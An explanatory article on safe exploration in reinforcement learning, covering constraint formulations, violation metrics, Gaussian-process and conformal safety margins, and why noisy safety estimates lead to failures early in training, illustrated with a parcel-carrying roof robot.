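# Exploration strategies in safe reinforcement learning when safety estimates are imprecise

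## What is safe exploration, and how is it measured?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Some trials cause damage, so safe exploration means gathering the experience the agent needs to learn while keeping the damage within a stated limit. This is hardest at the start of training, when the agent has the least data about which actions are harmful.

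Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels across a flat roof. The roof ends in a ledge without a railing, and the shortest route to the drop-off point runs beside it. At each time step, the robot is in some state, here its position and speed, and chooses an action, such as a push on the wheels. It then receives a numerical reward, such as one point for each parcel delivered, and enters a new state. If the probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function r(s, a). A policy, π(a | s), is the rule that the agent, here the robot, uses to choose an action in each state. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

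### Why an agent has to explore

The robot does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards at first, so it has to estimate them from the steps it has taken. Always choosing the action with the best estimate so far is a poor rule because, as *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996) explains, a few unlucky early samples can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. The robot then keeps choosing the mediocre action and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

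The most basic remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all available actions. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a wheel, *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes the usual extension, in which the agent learns a policy that outputs a single action and then adds Gaussian noise, so most actions it tries are close to the one it prefers. For physical machines, many researchers instead use noise from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, according to *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Successive values of this noise are similar, so the robot's actions tend to deviate in the same direction for a while instead of jittering.

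Other agents explore without added noise because their policy is itself random. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) compares the ε-greedy rule with Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(R/τ), where R is the action's estimated reward and τ is a setting called the temperature. The policy is almost greedy when τ is near 0 and becomes almost uniform as τ increases.

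Uncertainty bonuses direct the agent towards what it has not tried. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) adds to each estimated value a bonus equivalent to β/√n, where β is a constant and n is the effective number of earlier samples that resemble the state and action. An action with little data therefore gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the agent tries it.

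Local exploration adds small noise to an action already believed to be good and safe. Aggressive exploration tries actions that are far from anything the agent has tested, or whose safety the data do not yet support. Uniformly random actions and uncertainty bonuses can both produce aggressive exploration.

None of these rules takes danger into account. Suppose one of the robot's five actions steers it over the ledge, that action never has the highest estimated value, and ε is 0.05. The robot then has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step beside the ledge, and about an 87 per cent chance of falling at least once in 200 such steps.

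In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They observed that the ε-greedy rule does nothing to avoid such situations, and that a bad plan followed coherently over many steps could do more harm than isolated random actions. Engineers could often rely on hand-written rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it comes too near the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted that such rules work when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubted that anyone could list every way an agent running a power grid might fail. They suggested, among other things, limiting how far the agent strays from a baseline policy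 learned from demonstrations, and letting it explore freely only in regions where even the worst action does bounded harm.

### Ways of stating the constraint

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 OpenAI paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, recommends a constrained Markov decision process, which keeps the reward as it is and adds a separate cost function c(s, a) with a limit d. An alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot comes near the ledge. The paper argues against such penalties because the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe, and designers can't calculate the right size before training.

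What the limit applies to varies a good deal. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common forms. The most popular limits the expected total cost of an episode:

E[c(s₁, a₁) + … + c(s_H, a_H)] ≤ d,

where H is the number of steps. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car whose energy use must not exceed the charge in its battery before it reaches a charging station. The form is convenient because total cost has the same mathematical structure as total reward, so existing algorithms carry over with little change. It is also lenient. With a limit of 1, a policy that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the remaining one satisfies the constraint exactly.

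A stricter form requires c(s, a) ≤ d at every step. For example, the roof robot might have to stay at least half a metre from the ledge at all times. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists minimum distances and drug doses as cases that need this kind of rule. It describes the rule as significantly harder to satisfy than a limit on the total cost, because the policy must comply at every step, whatever random events occur.

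Designers can also define a set of failure states, such as every state in which the robot has left the roof, and cap the probability of ever entering it. That probability is awkward to optimise directly, so some researchers instead cap the expected number of steps spent in the set. Wachi and colleagues show that this number is never smaller than the probability of entering the set, so capping it at the same value is at least as strict.

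A violation is a step or an episode that breaks the constraint. A failure is a violation, such as a fall, that ends the episode.

### States that have not failed but cannot be saved

If the robot only avoids entering the failure set at the next step, it can still fall off the roof. Suppose it is heading straight for the ledge at 1 metre per second and can only brake, which slows it by 1 metre per second each second. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is its speed and b its deceleration, so it needs half a metre to stop. If the ledge is 30 centimetres away, the robot has not yet failed, but it can no longer avoid falling.

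*Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that a rule that only forbids entering the failure set can become impossible to obey. The states that matter are the viable ones, from which at least one course of action avoids failure forever. Together they form the viability kernel, and a system that leaves it fails within finite time.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) illustrates this with a toy model of a spaceship hovering above the ground, which has five states. Gravity is stronger lower down, and the ship can fire its thrusters at two levels or drop. State 5 is the crash. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable, although in state 3 only one action avoids an eventual crash. In state 4 the ship is still in the air, but its thrusters are too weak to overcome gravity, so it will crash whatever it does.

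Because real dynamics are noisy, requiring a policy to avoid failure forever is too strict. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call a state viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They also warn that some authors use "safe state" to mean a viable state, while others mean any state that has not failed, including one where a robot has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground.

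The distinction matters for learning because a mistake can become evident well after the agent makes it. One of the test tasks in Eisele and colleagues is Walker, a simulated two-legged machine that fails if its body rises above or drops below set heights, or if its torso tilts too far. Once it has pushed off too hard and is in the air, no correction can prevent the violation. The agent has to learn that the push caused the failure, even though the push broke no limit when it happened. It must also estimate the edge of the viability kernel from data, because the edge depends on dynamics it does not know.

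### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A reinforcement learning agent can have a safe final policy even if its training was unsafe, like a robot that fell off a roof 500 times while learning and never falls again. Definitions of safe reinforcement learning often blur safety during training with safety of the final policy. For example, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt a definition that calls for safety constraints in "the learning and/or deployment processes". *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses the term safe exploration only for the stricter requirement that every intermediate policy be safe as well as the final one.

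An agent with no knowledge of its environment cannot meet that demand, because it learns that an action is harmful only by taking it. Yang and colleagues therefore require a prior model whose range of predictions always includes the true outcome. Wei and colleagues assume no known safe actions, accept that violations will occur, and try to keep their total small. These goals differ, and a fair comparison of methods has to account for what each agent knew at the start.

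A measure of safe exploration also has to account for when the counting starts. Eisele and colleagues train their first model on data from a separate phase without safety constraints, using 30,000 interactions for a cart that balances a pole and 4 million for Walker. In their experiments, that phase could take place in simulation. On a physical machine, a count that began afterwards would leave out any damage done during data collection.

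In much of reinforcement learning, agents explore only in a simulator, where a fall does no harm. Yang and colleagues write that a high-fidelity simulator, or a very large set of recorded data, removes the need for safe exploration, but that perfect simulators are rarely available for robotics and autonomous driving, where the physics is complicated and data on particular tasks are scarce. Ray and colleagues had expected the same difficulty with systems that interact with people.

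Even small errors in a simulator can cause failures. If the simulator assumes brakes twice as strong as the real ones, the roof robot learns that it can stop from 1 metre per second in 25 centimetres, when it actually needs 50. A policy that never failed in simulation then drives the real robot off the roof the first time it gets close to the edge.

### Counting violations

Let g be the cost of a step minus its limit, so that a positive g is a violation and a negative g is slack. The obvious total adds up g over all of training and reports the result if it is positive. This is the soft violation. The hard violation replaces every negative g by zero before adding:

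soft = max(Σ g, 0)  hard = Σ max(g, 0)

Wei and colleagues, whose algorithm is designed to explore aggressively, give an example of how much soft and hard violation can differ. Let g be −1 in every odd-numbered episode and +1 in every even-numbered one, and run 100 episodes of one step each. The soft violation is zero, because the sum is 50 × (−1) + 50 × (+1) = 0. The hard violation is 50, because the 50 even-numbered episodes each broke the constraint by 1.

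Letting safe episodes cancel unsafe ones is reasonable for a quantity that averages out, such as energy drawn against a monthly budget, but it makes no sense for falls. It can also hide early violations. For example, ten episodes at +5 followed by fifty at −1 give a soft violation of zero and a hard violation of 50. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) counts only the positive part for this reason, since an agent could otherwise make up for large early violations by playing largely safe policies later.

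Papers use the word "hard" differently, so it needs checking against the formula. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) subtracts the limit from the expected total cost of each episode, then discards negative values. An episode below the limit therefore can't offset one above it, but low-cost steps can still offset high-cost steps within the same episode. Wei and colleagues discard negative values at each step, so steps can't offset each other either.

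An upper bound on the hard count also bounds the soft count, but not vice versa. Yu and colleagues prove that their hard count grows no faster than √K, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where K is the number of episodes. Going from 100 to 10,000 episodes therefore multiplies the bound by roughly ten, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero even though the total may keep rising. The bound still allows most of the violation to occur in the first few episodes.

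A robot that never leaves its charging dock can avoid every violation without learning its task, so theorists report violations together with regret, the reward lost over training compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint. For experiments, Ray and colleagues proposed measuring the final policy's reward, whether that policy satisfies the constraint, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training.

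The cost rate does not show whether violations are consecutive or scattered. Eight costly steps in a row may mean that the robot has driven deep into a forbidden strip, while eight isolated ones may mean that it brushed the edge and corrected itself each time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel et al., 2024) proposes a measure that separates the two cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps. It takes the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode and averages over episodes. If episodes are equally long and each contains eight costly steps, the cost rate is the same in both cases, but this measure is 8 when the steps are consecutive and 1 when they are all isolated.

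The measure suits tasks in which the episode continues after a violation. A fall from the roof ends the episode immediately and counts as a run of one step, so the number of falls during training is more informative for failures of that kind.

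## How does an agent estimate what is safe, and how does the estimate go wrong?

An agent can measure the cost of an action only by trying it, so it must predict the cost of actions it has not tried. A cautious agent adds a margin for uncertainty to each prediction and puts an action in its estimated safe set only if the total is below the limit. The size of the margin depends on assumptions about how quickly costs change and how noisy the measurements are. If those assumptions are wrong, the estimated safe set can contain actions that cause violations.

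### Predicting costs with a Gaussian process

Suppose the roof robot must take a bend beside the ledge and can choose its speed. It slides sideways in the bend, and the slide, which is the cost, must stay below 20 centimetres. The robot has taken the bend once, at 0.5 metres per second, and slid 8 centimetres.

A Gaussian process is a common way to extend such a result to other actions. It treats the unknown costs of all actions as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(a, a′), gives the covariance between the costs of actions a and a′, and is usually larger the closer they are. After one measurement y₁ at action a₁, the predicted cost m(a) and its standard deviation s(a) are

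m(a) = m₀ + k(a, a₁)(y₁ − m₀) / (k(a₁, a₁) + σ²)

s(a)² = k(a, a) − k(a, a₁)² / (k(a₁, a₁) + σ²),

where m₀ is the prediction before any data and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. With more measurements the formulas keep this shape, with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. The action counts as safe if m(a) + b·s(a) is below the limit, so b is the number of standard deviations that the agent keeps in reserve.

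For the robot, let m₀ be 15 centimetres and σ 1 centimetre, and let the kernel be 36·exp(−(a − a′)²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ, here 0.2 metres per second, sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. The single measurement then gives these estimates, in centimetres:

| Speed (m/s) | m | s | m + s | m + 2s | m + 4s | True slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 12.1 | 8 |
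| 0.6 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 11.9 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 15.7 | 20.5 | 30.1 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 35.5 | 23 |

With b = 2, the estimated safe set contains 0.5 and 0.6 but not 0.7. If the robot drives at 0.6 and slides 12 centimetres, the upper estimate for 0.7 falls from 20.5 to 19.7, so 0.7 is added to the set.

Other estimators also widen the margin where data are sparse. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), the margin is the sum of two terms, one for how much the function can change between neighbouring states and one for noise. Where the agent has no nearby data, the margin is infinite.

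### Costs that are linear in known features

Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, such as speed and load. The agent estimates the weights by regularised least squares, which fits the measured costs while penalising large weights. It then draws an ellipsoid around the estimate ŵ that should contain the true weights with high probability, and judges each action by the worst weights in the ellipsoid. In simplified form, an action with feature vector x counts as safe if

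ŵᵀx + b·√(xᵀA⁻¹x) ≤ limit, with A = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over the actions tried so far and λ is the strength of the penalty. The square root plays the part of s(a). Suppose λ is 1 and the robot has made 99 runs at speed 1 without a load, so that every feature vector was (1, 0). The square root is then 0.1 for another such run, but about 1 for a run at the same speed with a load of 1, because the robot has no data on what a load does.

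To be safe from the first step, the method also needs the designer to know one safe action for every state. Amani and colleagues prove that the method then avoids violations with high probability if b follows a formula in their theorem, but in their implementations they treat b as a tuning parameter.

A linear model lets the agent predict the cost of actions far from its data, which is risky if the true cost is curved. In the example above, a straight line through the true slide distances at 0.5 and 0.6 predicts 20 centimetres at 0.8, but the robot would actually slide 23. More runs at low speed would shrink the margin without correcting the prediction.

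### Learning from failures

Both methods need a cost that rises before the agent reaches the limit, as the slide does. Sometimes the agent observes only whether it has failed, so Heim and colleagues estimate safety from the failures. They measure a state's safety by the number of actions that keep the system viable or, when actions are continuous, by the volume of such actions. A state with a low measure leaves little room for error, and an unviable state has a measure of zero. Each action receives the measure of the state it leads to.

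The agent learns this measure with a Gaussian process. After each action, it records a zero if it has failed, and otherwise its current estimate for the state it has reached. Only the zeros for failure come directly from the environment. Once the agent has learned that every action in some state leads to failure, it gives that state a zero too, and later records a zero for the actions that lead there. This lets it trace a failure back to an earlier mistake.

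Heim and colleagues compute two sets from the same estimate, one cautious and one more optimistic. The agent chooses the action in the cautious set whose measure is most uncertain. It uses the more optimistic set to compute the values it records, because pessimistic values could lead it to wrongly label a viable action as unviable.

The failure rate was 8 per cent after 250 samples in a simulated spaceship task that started from a deliberately poor estimate, and 8 per cent after 500 samples for a simulated runner, modelled as a mass on a springy leg. Heim and colleagues conclude that the measure greatly reduces failures during learning, but they report no failure rate for exploration without it, so the size of the reduction is unclear. The runner failed most often along one edge of the viable set, where the true measure drops abruptly but the Gaussian process modelled the change as smooth.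 Heim and colleagues recommend the method for machines whose failures are costly but not critical, such as small legged robots.

Safety critics, which are neural networks trained to predict future cost or failure, also learn from experienced failures and have biases of their own.

### Unsafe actions included, safe actions excluded

The table for the bend shows both ways an estimated safe set can be wrong. With b = 1, the set includes 0.8 metres per second, at which the robot would slide 23 centimetres and violate the constraint. With b = 2, the set leaves out 0.7, which is safe. With b = 4, it leaves out 0.6 as well, and the robot can only repeat the speed it has already tried.

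If the agent mistakes an unsafe action for a safe one, trying it causes a violation, but the measurement then corrects the estimate, provided the agent survives. If the agent mistakes a safe action for an unsafe one, it loses reward and won't try the action to discover the mistake. It can discover the mistake only from nearby tests, and not at all if b is so large that no new test counts as safe.

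*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2018) describes the same choice in terms of α, the estimated probability of a violation that the user accepts for each test. The algorithm would never leave its initial safe area if α were 0, and would ignore safety if α were 1.

### Why a 95 per cent bound can fail

A normally distributed quantity lies within about two standard deviations of its mean 95 per cent of the time. This figure, which corresponds to b = 2, applies to one action at one moment, but a safe agent needs the bound to hold for every action it might choose, throughout training. If an upper bound fails with probability 2.5 per cent at each of 20 unrelated actions, it has a 40 per cent chance of failing for at least one of them.

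To keep the total probability of a violation below δ over N tests, Zimmer and colleagues allow each test a violation probability of α = δ/N. For a total risk of 5 per cent over 250 tests, α is 0.0002. Their proof assumes that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct. But in their main comparison, which ran 250 tests on a high-pressure fluid injection system, they used a much more lenient α of 0.5 or more.

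The kernel can be wrong too. Suppose the designer of the roof robot had set the length scale to 0.4 instead of 0.2, assuming the slide changes more slowly with speed. With b = 2, the upper estimate at 0.8 metres per second would then be 17.9 centimetres instead of 24.2, and the robot would classify a 23-centimetre slide as safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of methods that tune machines by trial, cites violations caused by wrong kernel settings. Many researchers fix these settings before the experiment, but according to the review, it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

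Fitting the settings to the data does not reliably fix the problem early on, when the data are few and clustered around one safe action. If the cost happens to be flat there, the fitted kernel may be too smooth for the region beyond. Fixed settings have another problem. With them, s(a) depends on where the agent tests but not on what it measures, so a surprising measurement shifts the prediction without widening the margin.

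Underestimating the noise also makes the margin too small. If the robot's measurements had 3 centimetres of noise instead of 1, s at the tested speed should be 2.7, not 1.0. Standard bounds assume that noise is equally strong everywhere, although a sensor may be less accurate at high speed. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives bounds for more general kinds of noise.

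### What happens when b is picked by hand

SafeOpt, an algorithm published in 2015, starts from inputs known to be safe and tests only those that its Gaussian process classifies as safe. Its safety proof needs a b large enough for the bound to hold at every input and every step. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula that a computer can evaluate during the run:

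b = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

Here R bounds the strength of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the regression, K is the matrix of kernel values between the tested inputs, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the space of functions generated by the kernel. Roughly, the norm measures how strongly the function varies by the standards of that kernel.

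As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical value of b with a rule of thumb. They cite examples that set b to a constant 2, 3 or 4. Such a constant can work well, but the safety proof no longer applies.

To see how much this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula always gives a b above 10, at least five times the popular value of 2. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, the function left that band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, but the number varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The test was demanding because the measurements came from only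 a quarter of the range that they checked, but an agent that has explored only around its starting point is in a similar position.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, counting a run as unsafe if it tested any input whose value fell below a safety threshold. Setting b = 2 led to 2,862 unsafe runs. When they used the formula with the correct norm and δ = 0.01, no runs were unsafe. When they entered a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although a δ of 0.01 should allow about 100 at most.

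That function was the worst of the 100 in a larger comparison, so its violation rates are not typical. The averages over all functions are lower:

| Setting | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm too low (2.5) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
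| Formula, correct norm (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

Final performance is 100 per cent if the algorithm finds the best input and 0 if it finds one that just meets the safety threshold. The correct formula prevented every violation, but in almost a third of the runs the algorithm never started exploring. Doubling the norm, as a careful user might, raised the share of runs that never started to more than two thirds.

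Fiedler and colleagues also found many violations with a length scale four times too long. The exact rate is uncertain because they report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 9.43 per cent for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case.

The formula is only as reliable as the norm that the user enters. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive a reliable bound on this norm from what they know about a machine. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm from data and give statistical guarantees for the estimate. In an additional experiment, their algorithm still explored safely when it used a different kernel from the one that had generated the test function, but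 the guarantees do not cover that case.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative, LoSBO, which is the last row of the table. It decides what is safe using a limit L on how fast the function can change and a limit on the noise, without using b. For the roof robot, suppose the slide grows by at most 60 centimetres for each additional metre per second, and measurements are off by at most 2 centimetres. From the run at 0.5, the robot can certify speeds up to 0.5 + (20 − 8 − 2)/60, or about 0.67 metres per second.

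An engineer may be able to obtain L from physics or a good simulation, which is an advantage over using the norm. But if L is too low, LoSBO is also unsafe. In their experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which is impossible when the function is unknown. They also warn against estimating L by experiment, because those experiments would already have to be safe.

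### How often 95 per cent intervals contain the truth

Many safety proofs assume that uncertainty estimates are correct. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for example, proves that its agent satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability, provided that the agent's set of learned models is well calibrated each time.

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, measured whether such estimates were correct. They simulated a small system with a quadratic term and a process with three connected water tanks. In both, the controller had a simple linear model and used a Gaussian process to learn what that model left out. Coverage is the share of test points that fall inside the nominal 95 per cent interval:

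| Kernel | Quadratic system | Tank 1 | Tank 2 | Tank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radial basis function (RBF) | 34.0% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 27.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 100.0% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

The RBF kernel assumes very smooth functions, while the Matérn kernels allow rougher ones. No kernel in the table reached 95 per cent coverage on every system. Matérn 3/2 had the lowest coverage on the quadratic system and almost complete coverage on all three tanks. The polynomial kernel matched the quadratic system exactly, but its coverage was below 95 per cent on Tanks 2 and 3.

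Accurate predictions did not guarantee good coverage either. On the quadratic system, the RBF kernel had a typical error of 0.23, compared with 0.38 for Matérn 5/2, but its coverage was less than half as high. Its predicted standard deviation averaged only 0.043, about a fifth of its typical error.

Approximations that save computing time can make safety estimates even less reliable. In another test on the quadratic system, the full Gaussian process covered 90 per cent of the test points, while a faster version that summarised the data with 20 representative points covered 5 per cent.

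In the first three of 12 exploration rounds on the quadratic system, the intervals contained the truth at only 37 per cent of the test points, even as the training data grew from 100 to 700 points. From the fourth round, they contained it at 100 per cent. Tonini and colleagues recorded no violations in any round, but this doesn't show that the early intervals were adequate. The controller used a b of about 2.5, planned for the worst case at each step and stayed close to a stabilising linear controller, any of which may have compensated for intervals that were too narrow. Tonini and colleagues warn that underestimated uncertainty can make the safe set too optimistic.

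### Correcting the margin with data

One remedy that Tonini and colleagues describe is to multiply s by a constant, chosen so that the intervals contain at least 95 per cent of a held-out set of measurements. If the intervals had to extend to 5 stated standard deviations instead of 1.96, the constant would be about 2.6. The correction is reliable only for actions like those in the held-out set, so measurements taken around 0.5 metres per second can't show whether the intervals are wide enough at 0.8.

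Conformal prediction sets error margins without a Gaussian process. In its simplest form, the agent compares its predictions with held-out measurements and uses a high quantile of the error sizes as the margin for new predictions. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains that the method works with any prediction model, including a neural network, and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For 95 per cent coverage, it needs at least 19 held-out errors, because with fewer the guaranteed interval is infinitely wide. It also assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Exploration breaks this assumption because later actions differ systematically from earlier ones.

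Online versions adjust the margin as results arrive. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) proposed this for safe optimisation because SafeOpt requires a known norm. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes the update, in which a running score changes by η(e − α) after each trial, where e is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate and η is the step size. A higher score makes b larger. With α = 0.1, one violation raises the score by 0.9η and each safe trial lowers it by 0.1η, so nine safe trials cancel one violation.

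This controls the long-run rate of violations but doesn't prevent individual ones, and b grows only after a violation. That may be acceptable when a violation means a robot brushes a soft barrier, but not when it means the robot falls off a roof.

Such guarantees are also weakest at the start. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies an online method to the errors of a learned model that predicts what the agent will observe next. The method bounds the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the margin, but the bound includes an extra term proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. With a target rate of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.05, that term is 20/T, so the bound exceeds 100 per cent for the first 20 steps and is still above 20 per cent after 100. The method therefore starts with its largest permitted margin and reduces it only as data accumulate.

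## Why does aggressive exploration cause failures early in training?

Early in training, an agent has data on only a few actions, so aggressive exploration makes it act on its least reliable safety estimates. Some unsafe actions look safe by chance, and an agent that seeks high reward or new information tends to pick those. Even a small risk per step adds up over many steps, and a single mistake can put the agent in a state it cannot recover from.

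### Unsafe actions that look safe

Suppose the roof robot can choose among 20 actions, all of which exceed the cost limit by 1 unit. It has only one measurement of each action's cost, taken from another robot's log, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 1 unit. If the robot accepts every action whose measured cost is below the limit, it accepts an unsafe action when the noise is below −1 unit, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. On average, it accepts about three of the 20 actions, and the chance that it accepts at least one is about 97 per cent.

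More data quickly makes the safety estimates more precise, because the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 25 measurements of each action, an unsafe action passes only if its average is five standard deviations too low, so almost none pass.

A safety margin helps even with a single measurement. If the robot adds two standard deviations to each measured cost before comparing it with the limit, the noise must be below −3 for an unsafe action to pass. The probability of this is about 0.13 per cent instead of 16. But the stricter test also turns away most safe actions. An action that is safe by 1 unit now passes only 16 per cent of the time. In the table, the margin is always two standard deviations of the average, so it shrinks as n grows:

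| Measurements per action (n) | Unsafe action passes, no margin | At least one of 20 passes, no margin | Unsafe action passes, with margin | Safe action passes, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 97% | 0.13% | 16% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 37% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.13% | 2.7% | under 0.001% | 84% |
| 25 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 99.9% |

The robot cannot safely collect the missing data by trying the actions, because measuring each of 20 unsafe actions 25 times would cause 500 violations.

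If the robot considered only two of the unsafe actions, the chance that at least one passed the test without a margin would fall from 97 per cent to 29. The example assumes that the errors are independent. With a Gaussian process, the errors of neighbouring actions are correlated, so it is less likely that any unsafe action passes, but when one does, its neighbours often pass too.

### Why the agent picks the wrong ones

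The noise in the example averages zero over all the measurements, but the measured cost of the unsafe actions that pass the test without a margin is on average 1.5 units too low, because an unsafe action passes only if its cost is greatly underestimated. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) describes this effect for decisions such as choosing a maintenance schedule within a budget. Even if the cost estimate for each schedule is unbiased, keeping only the schedules that appear to fit the budget favours those whose cost the planner has underestimated.

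Kim and Jang treat this as a case of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse* for choices between options ranked by estimated value. Suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option will overestimate its value by that amount on average.

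Maximising reward makes the problem worse if unsafe actions have high rewards, as the short route beside the ledge does. Suppose the robot also has 20 actions that are safe by 1 unit, again with one measurement each and no margin. The test has an 84 per cent chance of classifying each action correctly, so about 17 safe actions and three unsafe ones pass. An action drawn at random from this estimated safe set is unsafe about 16 per cent of the time. But if every unsafe action has a higher reward than every safe one, a robot that maximises reward takes an unsafe action whenever at least one passes, which happens 97 per cent of the time.

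An agent that seeks information has a similar problem. In the earlier example of the bend beside the ledge, a narrow margin let one unsafe speed into the estimated safe set, and that speed also had the most uncertain estimate. A robot that always tests the most uncertain speed in the set would therefore choose the unsafe one.

Similar errors affect neural networks that estimate total cost. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied algorithms that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting how heavily cost counts against reward, using the same cost estimate for both steps. When the algorithms reused data from earlier policies, errors in that estimate caused them to underestimate cost significantly, and the policies broke the constraint. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*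 (2026) also identifies underestimated cost as a key factor in violations during training. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, attribute violations to biased cost estimates together with exploration that ignores cost.

### Small risks add up

If the robot has a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step, its risk over 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. More generally, the probability of surviving T steps is

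(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_T),

where ε_t is the risk at step t, given that the agent has survived so far. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, use this product to show that an agent without outside help is certain to fail eventually if its risk per step never drops below some fixed positive value.

Learning should reduce the risk of falling, but it may not do so soon enough to prevent a fall. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent per step and halves after every 100 steps. The robot then has an 87 per cent chance of falling, and in almost three-quarters of those cases it first falls within 100 steps.

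Keeping the total risk low also requires a risk per step that is too small to verify early on. To keep its total risk of failure below 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, the robot must keep its risk at each step to about 0.005 per cent. It would need about 60,000 steps without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that its risk per step is that low.

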